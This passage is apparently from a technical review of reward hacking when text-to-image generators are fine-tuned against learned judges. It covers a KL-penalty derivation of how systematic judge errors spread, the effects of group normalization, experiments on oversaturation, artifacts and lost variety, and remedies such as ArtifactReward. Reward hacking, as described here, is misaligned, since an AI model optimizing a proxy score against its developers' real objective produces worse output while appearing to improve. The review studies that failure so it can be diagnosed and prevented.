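This comparison includes the base model, and the weakest judge left the editor slightly worse off than before training. Training with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge raised the subscore for carrying out the instruction from 6.72 to 6.87 but lowered the one for visual quality from 7.20 to 6.86. This is a small, direct example of what Chen and colleagues warned about, a poor judge making the pictures worse in one respect while improving them in another. Luo and colleagues also report that training with the 72-billion-parameter version was unstable, though it produced a modest gain. The best result, 6.89, came from an EditScore judge built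 on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B.

A large difference in accuracy thus predicted the outcome, but the two-point difference between GPT-4.1 and EditScore-7B did not. MJ-Bench shows the same pattern. The six judges' safety accuracies without ties ranged from 41% to 100% and agreed well with the human ranking of the generators, while their alignment accuracies ranged only from 56% to 70% and agreed poorly with that ranking. Benchmarks seem able to identify judges too weak to train on, but they are a poor guide for choosing between two decent ones. This evidence comes from a handful of training runs, and in the editing experiment a VLM also gave the final score.

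Luo and colleagues themselves think the spread of a judge's scores can matter more than its accuracy. They trained two versions of EditScore-7B on the same pictures, one with scores from GPT-4.1 and the other with scores from GPT-5. GPT-5 was the more accurate labeler, at 75.5% against 70.5%, but the two judges were almost equally accurate, at 63.8% and 63.7%. The judge trained on GPT-4.1's scores produced the better editor, which was rated 6.38 against 6.29 when GPT-4.1 was the rater and 5.83 against 5.77 when GPT-5 was. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the wider spread of that judge's scores, which had a standard deviation of 2.87 against 2.53.

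Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. Flow-GRPO normalizes the scores within each group, so doubling all of a judge's scores would change nothing. A wider spread would have to help in some other way, such as by producing fewer ties or making real differences larger relative to random variation between runs. The editors' scores also differ by less than a tenth of a point. Still, the experiment shows that better labels don't always produce a better judge, and that two judges with the same accuracy may not be interchangeable.

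*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) describes a version of the same test that needs fewer resources, applied to inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture). Each judge scores a set of candidate pictures, and the ones it scores highest and lowest become the pairs for a DPO run, with the same settings for every judge. The developer then compares the trained generators on a held-out measure.

Accuracy benchmarks are also limited because they use pictures from ordinary generators, while a judge in reinforcement learning scores pictures from a generator that its own scores are changing. *HPSv3++* (2026) treats this shift as something a judge must be trained to handle, and it reports 86.7% accuracy on HPDv3, the preference dataset of HPSv3. Even judges trained on the same data can change a generator in different ways. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compares HPSv3 with a judge built on an image generator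 and trained on the same human preferences. In matched Flow-GRPO runs, the generator trained with the new judge appeared better at structure, and the one trained with HPSv3 appeared better at following the prompt. Reward hacking began at a similar stage with both judges, and the paper compares them at step 1,020.

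## Why training magnifies a judge's errors

If a judge overrates one picture in twenty, fine-tuning can turn that error into a fault in most of the generator's output.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that a poorly tested judge causes misalignment has five premises:

1. The judge's score decides which pictures become more probable during training.
2. The judge's errors are systematic, meaning that the same feature wrongly raises or lowers the score in many pictures.
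3. The generator can produce the features that trigger the errors.
4. Training is strong enough to reach those features.
5. The tests that developers ran beforehand did not reveal the errors.

If all five premises are true, the faulty feature becomes more common and the developer gets no warning. Each premise is open to challenge.

Besides the judge's score, a KL penalty influences the generator by holding it near the base model. Many developers also add up the scores of several judges. But the penalty depends on a picture's probability, not its quality, so if the base model makes two pictures equally often, training favors the one with the higher score. Extra judges help only where their errors differ, and the summed score still has errors of its own. In *Pref-GRPO*'s experiments fine-tuning the generator FLUX.1-dev, adding CLIP's score to that of the preference model HPSv2 reduced reward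 hacking but did not eliminate it.

Random errors would do much less harm than systematic ones, because they mostly cancel out over thousands of pictures. *Pref-GRPO* tested this by reversing a random 10% of the judge's pairwise verdicts during training. The test used UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts for which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each picture meets the prompt's requirements. The generator scored 67.9 with the reversed verdicts and 69.5 without them, compared with 61.3 for the base model. The argument that training magnifies a judge's errors therefore applies to systematic errors. The judges in the same experiments had such errors, since training on HPSv2 made pictures oversaturated and training on UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark. Random errors would not have pushed pictures for unrelated prompts toward the same look.

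In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that these patterns arise because a judge compresses many qualities of an output into one number. Outputs of very different quality can then get the same score, and simple features that accompanied high ratings in the judge's training data, such as strong contrast, can come to dominate the score.

Reinforcement learning can magnify a judge's errors about strong color or dark lighting, because these are ordinary features of photographs and artwork that base models already produce. Errors about pictures no generator would make, such as meaningless patterns of pixels, stay out of reach because reinforcement learning can only reinforce pictures that the generator produces. Methods that send the judge's gradient into the generator have less of this protection, because the gradient can point toward pictures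 the generator has never made.

Developers can also stop training early or strengthen the KL penalty before a judge's error dominates the generator's output. Either works if they know when to stop, but the score doesn't show them when, because it keeps rising even after problems begin. Problems can also appear early. In *Pref-GRPO*, the pictures from the generator trained on HPSv2 began to collapse at around step 160.

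The premise about testing is the easiest one for a developer to make false. Using only a benchmark of pairs, Chen and colleagues found that HPS-v2.1 scored below chance on safety, and a developer who knew that result could have chosen another judge. The argument therefore applies to errors that nobody looked for, or that the usual checks miss. A second judge can miss them too. After training on HPSv2, FLUX.1-dev did worse on three tests of how well pictures match their prompts. Yet PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetics predictor, none of which was used in that training, all gave its pictures higher average scores than the base model's. A developer who used only those three as held-out measures would have concluded that the training had worked.

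### The exponential effect of an error

The judge's score for a picture $x$ can be written as the picture's true value plus an error:

$$r(x) = v(x) + e(x)$$

Here, a picture's true value is how well it serves the true objective, on the same scale as the score. The notation omits the prompt for brevity.

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ seeks the distribution $p$ that maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the base model. To find the best possible $p$, define a new distribution:

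$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{base}}(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the score turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r(x)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

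The first term on the right does not depend on $p$. The divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum. Training that reached it would multiply each picture's probability under the base model by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescale. Splitting the score into its two parts gives

$$p^*(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{v(x)}{\beta}\right) \exp\!\left(\frac{e(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

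The error thus has the same exponential effect on a picture's probability as the true value. Halving $\beta$ squares both factors.

In an example with invented numbers, 95% of the base model's pictures are ordinary, with a true value of 1 and a judge's score of 0.6. The other 5% are oversaturated, with a true value of 0.3 and a score of 0.8. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the weight of ordinary pictures by $\exp(6)$, about 403, and that of oversaturated pictures by $\exp(8)$, about 2,981. The new weights are 0.95 × 403 = 383 and 0.05 × 2,981 = 149, so oversaturated pictures rise from 5% of the output to 149 / (383 + 149), or 28%. The table also gives the optimum for weaker penalties.

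| Penalty strength β | Oversaturated share | Mean score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 74% | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The mean score rises in every row while the mean true value falls. This fall comes from the judge's errors, not the penalty. With a perfect judge, whose score equaled the true value, a $\beta$ of 0.1 would have cut the oversaturated share to about 0.005%.

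It might seem that a rare flaw would be safe to ignore, but rarity gives surprisingly little protection. If a flaw occurs in a fraction $q$ of the base model's pictures and raises the score by $g$, it reaches half of the output when

$$\beta = \frac{g}{\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

For the oversaturated pictures, with $g = 0.2$ and $q = 0.05$, this happens at a $\beta$ of about 0.068. If only one picture in a million had the flaw, it would happen at about 0.014. A flaw that is 50,000 times rarer therefore takes over when the penalty is only about five times weaker.

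The flaw's rarity also makes it hard to detect in a test. When a tester draws two pictures at random from the base model, the chance of getting one ordinary and one oversaturated picture is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. Only these mixed pairs can reveal the judge's mistake. If the flaw affected one picture in a thousand, a test with 1,000 pairs would contain about two such pairs, and getting both wrong would lower the judge's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Training with a $\beta$ of 0.02 would still raise the share of flawed pictures to 96%.

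These figures describe the best possible distribution, which real training rarely reaches because it runs for a limited number of steps and the network cannot represent every distribution. Stopping early has a similar effect to a stronger penalty. Which errors a generator picks up first also depends on how sharply the score changes with small changes to a picture. The formula is best read as showing which way training pushes and how quickly the pressure grows as the penalty weakens, but it does not predict the share of bad pictures in any particular run.

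### Blind spots and wrong preferences

The judge in the example has a wrong preference, because it scores the worse pictures higher. If it instead had a blind spot, ignoring saturation and giving every picture a score of 0.6, the exponential factors would cancel, and oversaturated pictures would stay at 5% of the output however weak the penalty was.

A blind spot can still do harm, because image quality can get worse in ways that don't affect the score. This can happen when a flaw the judge misses is more common in pictures with a feature it rewards. Suppose the tennis generator bends the racket in 5% of its ordinary pictures and 20% of its oversaturated ones, and the judge rewards oversaturation but ignores bent rackets. Under the base model, about 6% of all rackets are bent. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, 74% of pictures are oversaturated and 16% of rackets are bent. Quality can also drift because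 changing a network's weights to improve one feature often alters others, and only the KL penalty pulls an unscored feature back toward the base model.

On pairs of images that differ only in the flaw, a judge's accuracy excluding ties is close to 50% if it has a blind spot and below 50% if it has a wrong preference. HPS-v2.1 scored 41.3% on safety in MJ-Bench, which suggests a wrong preference, though a mild one when averaged over many kinds of picture. If a developer trains harder by weakening the penalty, a wrong preference does steadily more damage, whereas a blind spot does damage only to the extent that something else changes the unscored feature.

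### How group normalization enlarges small differences

*Pref-GRPO* attributes much of the reward hacking in group-relative training to dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores, $\sigma$. Preference models often give similar pictures nearly identical scores, which makes $\sigma$ very small. Dividing by $\sigma$ then turns a trivial difference in score into a large advantage, which the paper calls an "illusory advantage".

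Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, illustrate this with two groups of CLIP scores:

| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.360, 0.370, 0.380, 0.390 | −1.342, −0.447, 0.447, 1.342 |
| 0.366, 0.367, 0.368, 0.369 | −1.342, −0.447, 0.447, 1.342 |

The differences in the second group are a tenth as large and may be only noise in the judge's scores, yet they change the generator just as much.

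*Pref-GRPO* expresses this claim mathematically as a gradient proportional to $1/\sigma$, which is true for a score difference of fixed size. But the differences within a group shrink along with $\sigma$, so the advantages always have a standard deviation of 1 unless every score is the same. The problem is therefore that updates fail to shrink as the scores bunch together, not that they grow without limit.

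Normalization also weakens the KL penalty. If $\sigma$ is treated as fixed, maximizing $\mathbb{E}[r]/\sigma - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$ is the same as maximizing $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\sigma D_{\text{KL}}$, so the penalty's strength on the scale of the raw scores is $\beta\sigma$. The two groups of CLIP scores have standard deviations of about 0.011 and 0.0011, so a $\beta$ of 1 acts like 0.011 for one prompt and 0.0011 for the other. The penalty is weakest for prompts where the judge's scores differ least between pictures.

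*Pref-GRPO* addresses this with pairwise comparisons. It scores each picture by its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins within a group of eight. The paper attributes the improvement partly to the wider spread of win rates. This is not a full explanation, because the method then divides the win rates by their standard deviation, which removes the extra spread. A likelier reason is that a ranking limits the influence of any one picture. Among eight raw scores, a single extreme one can have an advantage as high as 2.65, whereas the top picture in a consistent ranking of eight always gets 1.53. A ranking still treats a difference of 0.001 as a full step, so illusory advantages remain between nearly tied pictures.

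The experiments trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with different judges. Higher scores mean that the pictures matched their prompts better.

| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.8 | 64.9 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
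| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 |

The row in which UnifiedReward's scores become win rates is the most informative, because only the use of the scores changes, not the judge. This change gained 0.7 points on UniGenBench. Replacing UnifiedReward with UnifiedReward-Think, which compares pictures directly, gained another 5.1. *Pref-GRPO* concludes that relative comparison is the key stabilizing factor. The sample pictures support this for the drift toward darkness, most of which disappeared when the same judge's scores became win rates. But most of the improvement in agreement with the prompt came with the new judge.

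HPSv2's scores within a group were closer together than UnifiedReward's, and it also led to reward hacking sooner. This fits the explanation, but the two judges differ in many other ways. The UniGenBench scores come from a VLM, which agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 83% of the 400 verdicts checked. With that much error, a gap of 0.7 points is too small to rely on, but a gap of 5.1 is more convincing. The comparisons also take longer, with scoring taking 7 seconds per training step instead of 3.

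Sun and colleagues tested the diagnosis in another way, by changing the formula for the advantage. They remove the division by the group's standard deviation and use

$$A_i = \text{sign}(\Delta r_i)\, |\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}$$

where $\Delta r_i$ is the difference between a picture's score and the group's mean, and $\gamma$ is a positive number. Small differences then count for much less than large ones. A normalization over the whole batch keeps the updates to a manageable size. With the same judges, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.67 on GenEval after this training and 0.54 after training with DanceGRPO. On the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, the difference was only 0.53 to 0.51.

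This is fairly good evidence that normalization contributes to reward hacking. But the new formula relies on large score differences being trustworthy. If a judge strongly overrates the image of the glowing orange court, that image's advantage is large, and raising it to a higher power makes the problem worse. Changing the normalization can reduce the influence of noise, but it cannot correct a judge's strong preference for the wrong image.

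### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out to prove that reward hacking is inevitable without some restraint on training. Their proof concerns a generator that maximizes the average score and nothing else. An average cannot be higher than its highest member, so the best such a generator can do is to make only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt:

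$$p(x \mid c) = \delta(x - x^*), \qquad x^* = \arg\max_x r(x, c)$$

The symbol $\delta$ stands for a distribution with all its probability on a single picture. If several pictures share the top score, any mixture of them is equally good. The exponential formula gives the same result as $\beta$ falls toward zero, because the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring pictures.

The result requires a generator that can represent any distribution, training that reaches the optimum, and no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, every picture that the base model can make keeps some probability. The score must also have isolated peaks instead of a plateau. A detector that gives the maximum score to any picture with four giraffes has a wide plateau, and a generator could reach that score with many different pictures.

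Jena and colleagues define reward hacking as making only a very small set of pictures, so their proof also covers a perfect judge. If the score equaled the true value, the generator would make only the single best picture for each prompt. This would seriously reduce variety without reducing the quality of individual pictures. Hong and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean that optimization makes pictures worse, and the theorem does not show that this must happen.

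Clark and colleagues saw reward hacking as a sign of deficiencies in the judges, while Jena and colleagues argue that it is an unavoidable result of maximizing an average score. Both can be right, because the objective makes the generator concentrate on a few pictures, and the judge's errors determine whether those pictures are good. The proof explains why one remedy that Clark and colleagues tried failed. They switched off a random part of the judge's network at each step, but averaged over many steps, such a judge is equivalent to a fixed judge with its own highest-scoring picture.

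Jena and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL, using DRaFT with either PickScore or HPSv2 as the judge. The variety of the images collapsed even when they trained only LoRA weights, a small set of added weights that limits how much the generator can change. The trained generators also consistently scored below their base models on CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its prompt. When they added a KL penalty, Stable Diffusion XL gave good results at a strength of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1. A strength that works for one generator may therefore be useless or harmful for another, and each value they tried took 32 GPU-hours of training.

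In practice, two training methods can reach similar scores while losing very different amounts of variety along the way. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compares PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with LOOP, a variant that draws several pictures for each prompt. On four animal prompts, with an aesthetic score as the target, PPO's pictures had the least variety every time. Drawing more pictures per prompt in LOOP raised both the score and the variety. This is a small test, and it does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the endpoint.

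Favoring high scores can also reduce variety when the generator's weights don't change. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) describes methods that favor high-scoring candidates during generation. A stronger preference for high scores leaves fewer distinct candidates, so the finished pictures can become more alike.

### Over-optimization in language models and image generators

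Researchers first studied this effect systematically in language models. To avoid the cost of human ratings, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and recorded both scores. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the large one's score peaked and then fell. The large model's score rose more before falling when the smaller reward model had more parameters or more training data.

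The two-picture example has no such peak, because the judge is wrong about the only difference between the pictures, but adding a third kind of picture produces one. Suppose half of the base model's pictures are botched, with a true value of 0.5 and a score of 0.4, while 49% are ordinary and 1% are oversaturated, with the same values and scores as before. The mean true value rises from 0.74 for the base model to 0.86 at a $\beta$ of 0.1, mostly because botched pictures become rarer. It then drops to 0.63 at 0.05 and 0.30 at 0.02, as oversaturated pictures become more common. A judge that is right about common faults but wrong about a rare one can therefore improve the generator at first, which makes the later decline easy to miss.

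Comparable measurements for image generators mostly use other judges instead of people. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on CLIP's score alone and tracked its scores from three other judges: the preference models HPS and HP, and ICT, which rates how well a picture matches its text.

| Training step | CLIP (trained on) | ICT | HPS | HP |
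|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

The figures are changes relative to the base model. Both measures of agreement with the prompt improved, and both preference scores fell. In the last part of training, between steps 300 and 400, the CLIP score rose by less than one percentage point while the HP score fell by more than three.

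This resembles the pattern in language models, as do the results of Jena and colleagues and *Pref-GRPO*. But these experiments do not establish a scaling law for image generators, because they do not track human ratings throughout training or vary the judge's size while keeping its training data the same.

### Different ceilings for different prompts

Ba and colleagues propose a cause of reward hacking that concerns the prompts. The highest score that an acceptable picture can reach varies from prompt to prompt. They show this by generating 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and plotting the ICT scores, which cover clearly different ranges. Yet common training methods, they argue, pursue one target for all prompts by minimizing

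$$\mathcal{L}(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R^k(x)$$

where $R^k$ is the score from judge $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $C$ is a constant that stands for the highest possible total. For a prompt whose acceptable pictures cannot reach $C$, the training continues to push past what they can score. Ba and colleagues call a picture reward-hacked if some judge scores it above anything an acceptable picture for that prompt could get, while people would rate it below the worst acceptable one.

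As stated, the argument has a gap. A constant has no effect on the gradient, so minimizing $C - R$ is the same as maximizing $R$ for any $C$, and the constant cannot itself cause reward hacking. The damage comes from training without a stopping point against a judge that scores some unacceptable pictures above every acceptable one. In the oversaturation example, ordinary pictures can reach a score of 0.6, so training a generator to reach 0.6 and go no further would not push it to oversaturate. Read this way, the account adds something useful to the exponential formula, because the right stopping point would differ between prompts, and a single penalty strength cannot set a different one for each.

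The method estimates a stopping point for each prompt. Before training, the base model makes 50 pictures per prompt, and the program keeps the scores of those that no other picture beats on every judge at once. These scores form the Pareto frontier. Training then moves the scores of weaker pictures toward this frontier by the shortest overall route, using a technique called optimal transport. Later in training, the frontier comes from the generator's newest pictures, so the target can rise.

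Ba and colleagues name weak judges as the second cause. On two sets of human preferences, CLIP was right 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP 88.5%. They assume, but don't prove, that less accurate judges are easier to exploit. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checked for early signs of collapse. If it found any, it removed the responsible judge and returned the generator to an earlier version. It removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, and kept ICT and HP to the end.

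That outcome broadly supports the assumption, but accuracy did not determine the order, since CLIP was much less accurate than HPS yet lasted three times as long. ICT, HP and one of the two preference datasets also come from earlier work by some of the same researchers, which may inflate the accuracies of those two judges. The instructions to GPT-4o included sample pictures of collapse under all four judges, with oversaturated color transitions for HP and a loss of depth for ICT, so high accuracy seems to delay the failure but not rule it out.

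Ba and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, and ten annotators preferred the new pictures to the base model's in 76% of comparisons and to those from ordinary training on all four judges in 80%. All four judges rated 17.1% of the new pictures above the base model's, compared with 13.4% for ordinary training. However, a version that used the prompt-specific ceilings without optimal transport reached only 13.7%. If ignoring those ceilings were the main cause of reward hacking, accounting for them should have helped more by itself. The full method also removes weak judges and updates its targets during training, and more of its advantage may come from those steps.

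## Visual artifacts, oversaturated color and loss of variety

The usual sign of reward hacking is that the training score keeps rising while held-out measures, whether human ratings or other judges' scores, level off or fall.

### Why the training score hides reward hacking

Reporting progress with the judge used for training can be misleading, as figures from Clark and colleagues show. Before fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an average HPSv2 score of 0.2695. The best of seven other generators they compared, including DALL-E 2 and an early version of Stable Diffusion XL, scored 0.2786. Fine-tuning on HPSv2 raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score to 0.3467, a gain more than eight times its original gap to the best of the seven. Yet Clark and colleagues describe the fine-tuned generator's pictures as overfit to the judge, with less variety and less photorealism. When they trained on PickScore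 instead, which is also based on human preferences, the HPSv2 score rose only to 0.2875, so most of the larger gain was probably specific to HPSv2.

The problem may not be visible early in training. According to *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training score and a held-out PickScore rise together at first. In longer runs, PickScore levels off or falls, while the training score fluctuates or reaches a plateau.

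In the same experiments, the judge tended to give higher scores to images with people in them, and the generator sometimes added human figures that weren't in the prompt. The generator also drifted toward an anime or illustrated style when the prompt didn't specify realism. A single anime image isn't faulty, so a reviewer would have to look at many images to notice the drift.

A held-out judge makes errors too, so a fall in its score does not prove that the pictures got worse. The evidence is stronger when several different measures fall together, and stronger still when people also rate the pictures as worse.

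### One generator, four training signals

Hong and colleagues compared the effects of different judges on the same generator, Janus-Pro, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Janus-Pro generates an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model generates text, rather than by diffusion. In each run they fine-tuned it for about 3,000 steps on one of four signals: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, the two combined, or ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to check whether an image matches its prompt.

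They tracked eight scores throughout training. HPS, PickScore, Aesthetic Score and the VLM-based DeQA measure appearance or preference. Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore measure agreement with the prompt, and UnifiedReward measures both.

| Training signal | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Grounding DINO, ORM | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated color |
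| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simple scenes centered on the objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simple scenes centered on the objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Moderate, steadier gains | No clear pattern reported | Still oversaturated |

Training on each judge mostly raised that judge's own score and those of similar judges. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the four signals. The HPS run was the least stable, and Hong and colleagues plotted only its first 1,200 steps because the scores began to collapse soon afterward.

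The visual patterns follow from what each judge rewards. HPS gives higher scores to striking color, and the generator produced it at the expense of realism and object placement. Grounding DINO and ORM mainly require recognizable objects that match the prompt, and a plain scene is enough for that. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO did not remove the garish color, because training still favored gains in HPS. Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern with judges that score lettering, where generators cover the picture with unnaturally large text.

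Visual artifacts appeared under all four signals, including tennis rackets that could not physically exist, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines, and in one case a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call this a systematic blind spot that current judges share.

That description fits the evidence better than the idea that the judges caused Janus-Pro to make artifacts. Hong and colleagues also tracked a score for the absence of artifacts, and it did not rise meaningfully in any of the four runs. Training failed to remove the artifacts, but this result does not show that it created them. HPS training did, however, clearly make the color more extreme.

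### The test on 202 pairs

Hong and colleagues tested the judges directly on 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but people had marked one as free of artifacts and the other as containing them. A judge earned 1 point for scoring the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for scoring the faulty image higher. The last column of the table leaves out ties and is calculated from the published counts.

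| Judge | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy, tie = 0.5 | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 | 39.6% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 41.6% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 | 51.5% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 53.5% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 73.6% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 78.0% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 78.2% |
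| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 68.2% |

The judges with middling scores failed in two different ways. HPS, which scored 0.53, never tied and was right about half the time. Grounding DINO, which scored 0.58, tied on 71% of the pairs, while ORM tied on 74% and UnifiedReward on 46%. When these three did not tie, they picked the clean image about three times in four.

In each of the four sample pairs that Hong and colleagues print, Grounding DINO gave the two images identical scores, as one would expect from a judge that checks only whether the right objects are present. HPS scored the faulty image higher in all four pairs, though mostly by small margins.

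Preference models rarely give tied scores, so the absence of ties does not mean that HPS detected the faults. Guessing would get 108 or more pairs right about 18% of the time. A generator trained on HPS therefore receives a mostly random signal about artifacts.

Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, a measure of image quality that ignores the prompt, did worse than guessing. Chance alone would produce a result as bad as Aesthetic Score's only about 1% of the time. The two images in a pair can differ in other ways, so both judges may be giving higher scores to some color or composition that often accompanied the artifacts, rather than to the artifacts themselves. Training a generator on these scores would have much the same effect either way, because the faulty pictures would still score higher.

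### Adding a judge for artifacts

As a remedy, Hong and colleagues built an extra judge, ArtifactReward, from an off-the-shelf VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It looks at a picture and answers whether the picture contains artifacts. Its score is the probability of "no", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no":

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Only the wording of the question changed, not the VLM's weights. A program found which of about 200 labeled images the VLM judged wrongly, generated criticisms of the question based on those errors, and rewrote it. It kept the versions that best separated clean images from faulty ones and repeated the process. The first version asked only whether any artifacts looked unrealistic. One of the final versions mentioned irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and told the VLM to ignore deliberate artistic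 styles.

On the 202 pairs, ArtifactReward was right 161 times, wrong 39 times and tied twice, for an accuracy of 0.80. It is unclear from the method description whether the tuning images overlap with the test pairs. If they do, 0.80 overstates its accuracy. Excluding ties, its accuracy is 80.5%, only slightly above the 78% of Grounding DINO and UnifiedReward, so its main advantage is that it rarely ties. The same VLM scored about as well as guessing on the text-to-image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, so a poor general judge can apparently be useful when it answers one narrow question.

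Hong and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with ArtifactReward added to each signal. They also added it to T2I-R1, an existing procedure that combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and another VLM. The table gives ratings from WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the pictures. Each cell shows the rating without ArtifactReward, then with it.

| Training signal | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
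|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| HPS | 0.4515 → 0.5760 | 0.6115 → 0.5470 | 0.4745 → 0.6605 | 0.6530 → 0.5815 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.4100 → 0.5550 | 0.4395 → 0.5065 | 0.5170 → 0.6295 | 0.5435 → 0.5465 |
| ORM | 0.4750 → 0.5600 | 0.5060 → 0.5095 | 0.5800 → 0.6355 | 0.5975 → 0.5840 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.4805 → 0.5765 | 0.5960 → 0.5210 | 0.5697 → 0.6470 | 0.6755 → 0.5880 |
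| T2I-R1 | 0.4945 → 0.5580 | 0.5675 → 0.5195 | 0.5925 → 0.6450 | 0.6730 → 0.6000 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every comparison. The largest gain, 0.186, came in the larger model trained with HPS, the run in which a judge had reduced realism the most. The realism score of the smaller model trained with HPS rose from 0.4515 to 0.5760. Ratings for agreement with the prompt improved in nine of the ten comparisons and barely changed in the other.

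Aesthetic ratings fell in every run that included HPS, and slightly in the ORM run on the larger model. Hong and colleagues regard this as an expected side effect of less exaggerated color. That is plausible, and it also means that GPT-4o and HPS rate aesthetics similarly. Training the larger model with HPS as the only judge lowered its realism from 0.5470 to 0.4745 and its agreement with the prompt from 0.4340 to 0.4160, but raised GPT-4o's aesthetic rating from 0.5528 to 0.6530.

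The smaller model's realism rose under every signal, even without ArtifactReward. HPS and Grounding DINO thus improved realism in the weaker generator but reduced it in the stronger one, perhaps because the weaker one still had ordinary faults that training with these judges could correct. This pattern comes from two model sizes in one set of experiments, so it needs confirmation.

All these ratings are automatic. On a second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned language models to rate the pictures, ArtifactReward mostly improved the scores, though the perception score fell slightly when Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to HPS and Grounding DINO on the larger model. A third benchmark, EvalAlign, also relies on a VLM. Its score for faithfulness to reality rose in every comparison, for example from 0.8538 to 1.0676 for the larger model trained with HPS. None of these judges supplied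 the training signal, but ArtifactReward is also a VLM, and the judges may miss the same artifacts it does. Human ratings of the finished generators would be a stronger test.

### Loss of variety

Clark and colleagues reported in 2023 that Stable Diffusion 1.4 lost variety when they fine-tuned it on the LAION aesthetics predictor. They used 45 prompts that each named a common animal. The pictures improved at first, then became near-copies of one high-scoring image.

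Other judges had different side effects. Training on HPSv2 made pictures more colorful and less photographic. A generator trained on a mix of preference and aesthetic scores sometimes drew elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. In a deliberately artificial case, Clark and colleagues rewarded pictures that were hard to compress. When this training went too far, it produced harsh texture and an octopus with more than eight arms.

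They tried to restore variety by rewarding differences between pictures made in the same batch, measured first by comparing pixels and then with LPIPS, a neural measure of how different two images look. Neither measure was satisfactory. A large weight on LPIPS made the pictures more varied, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylized.

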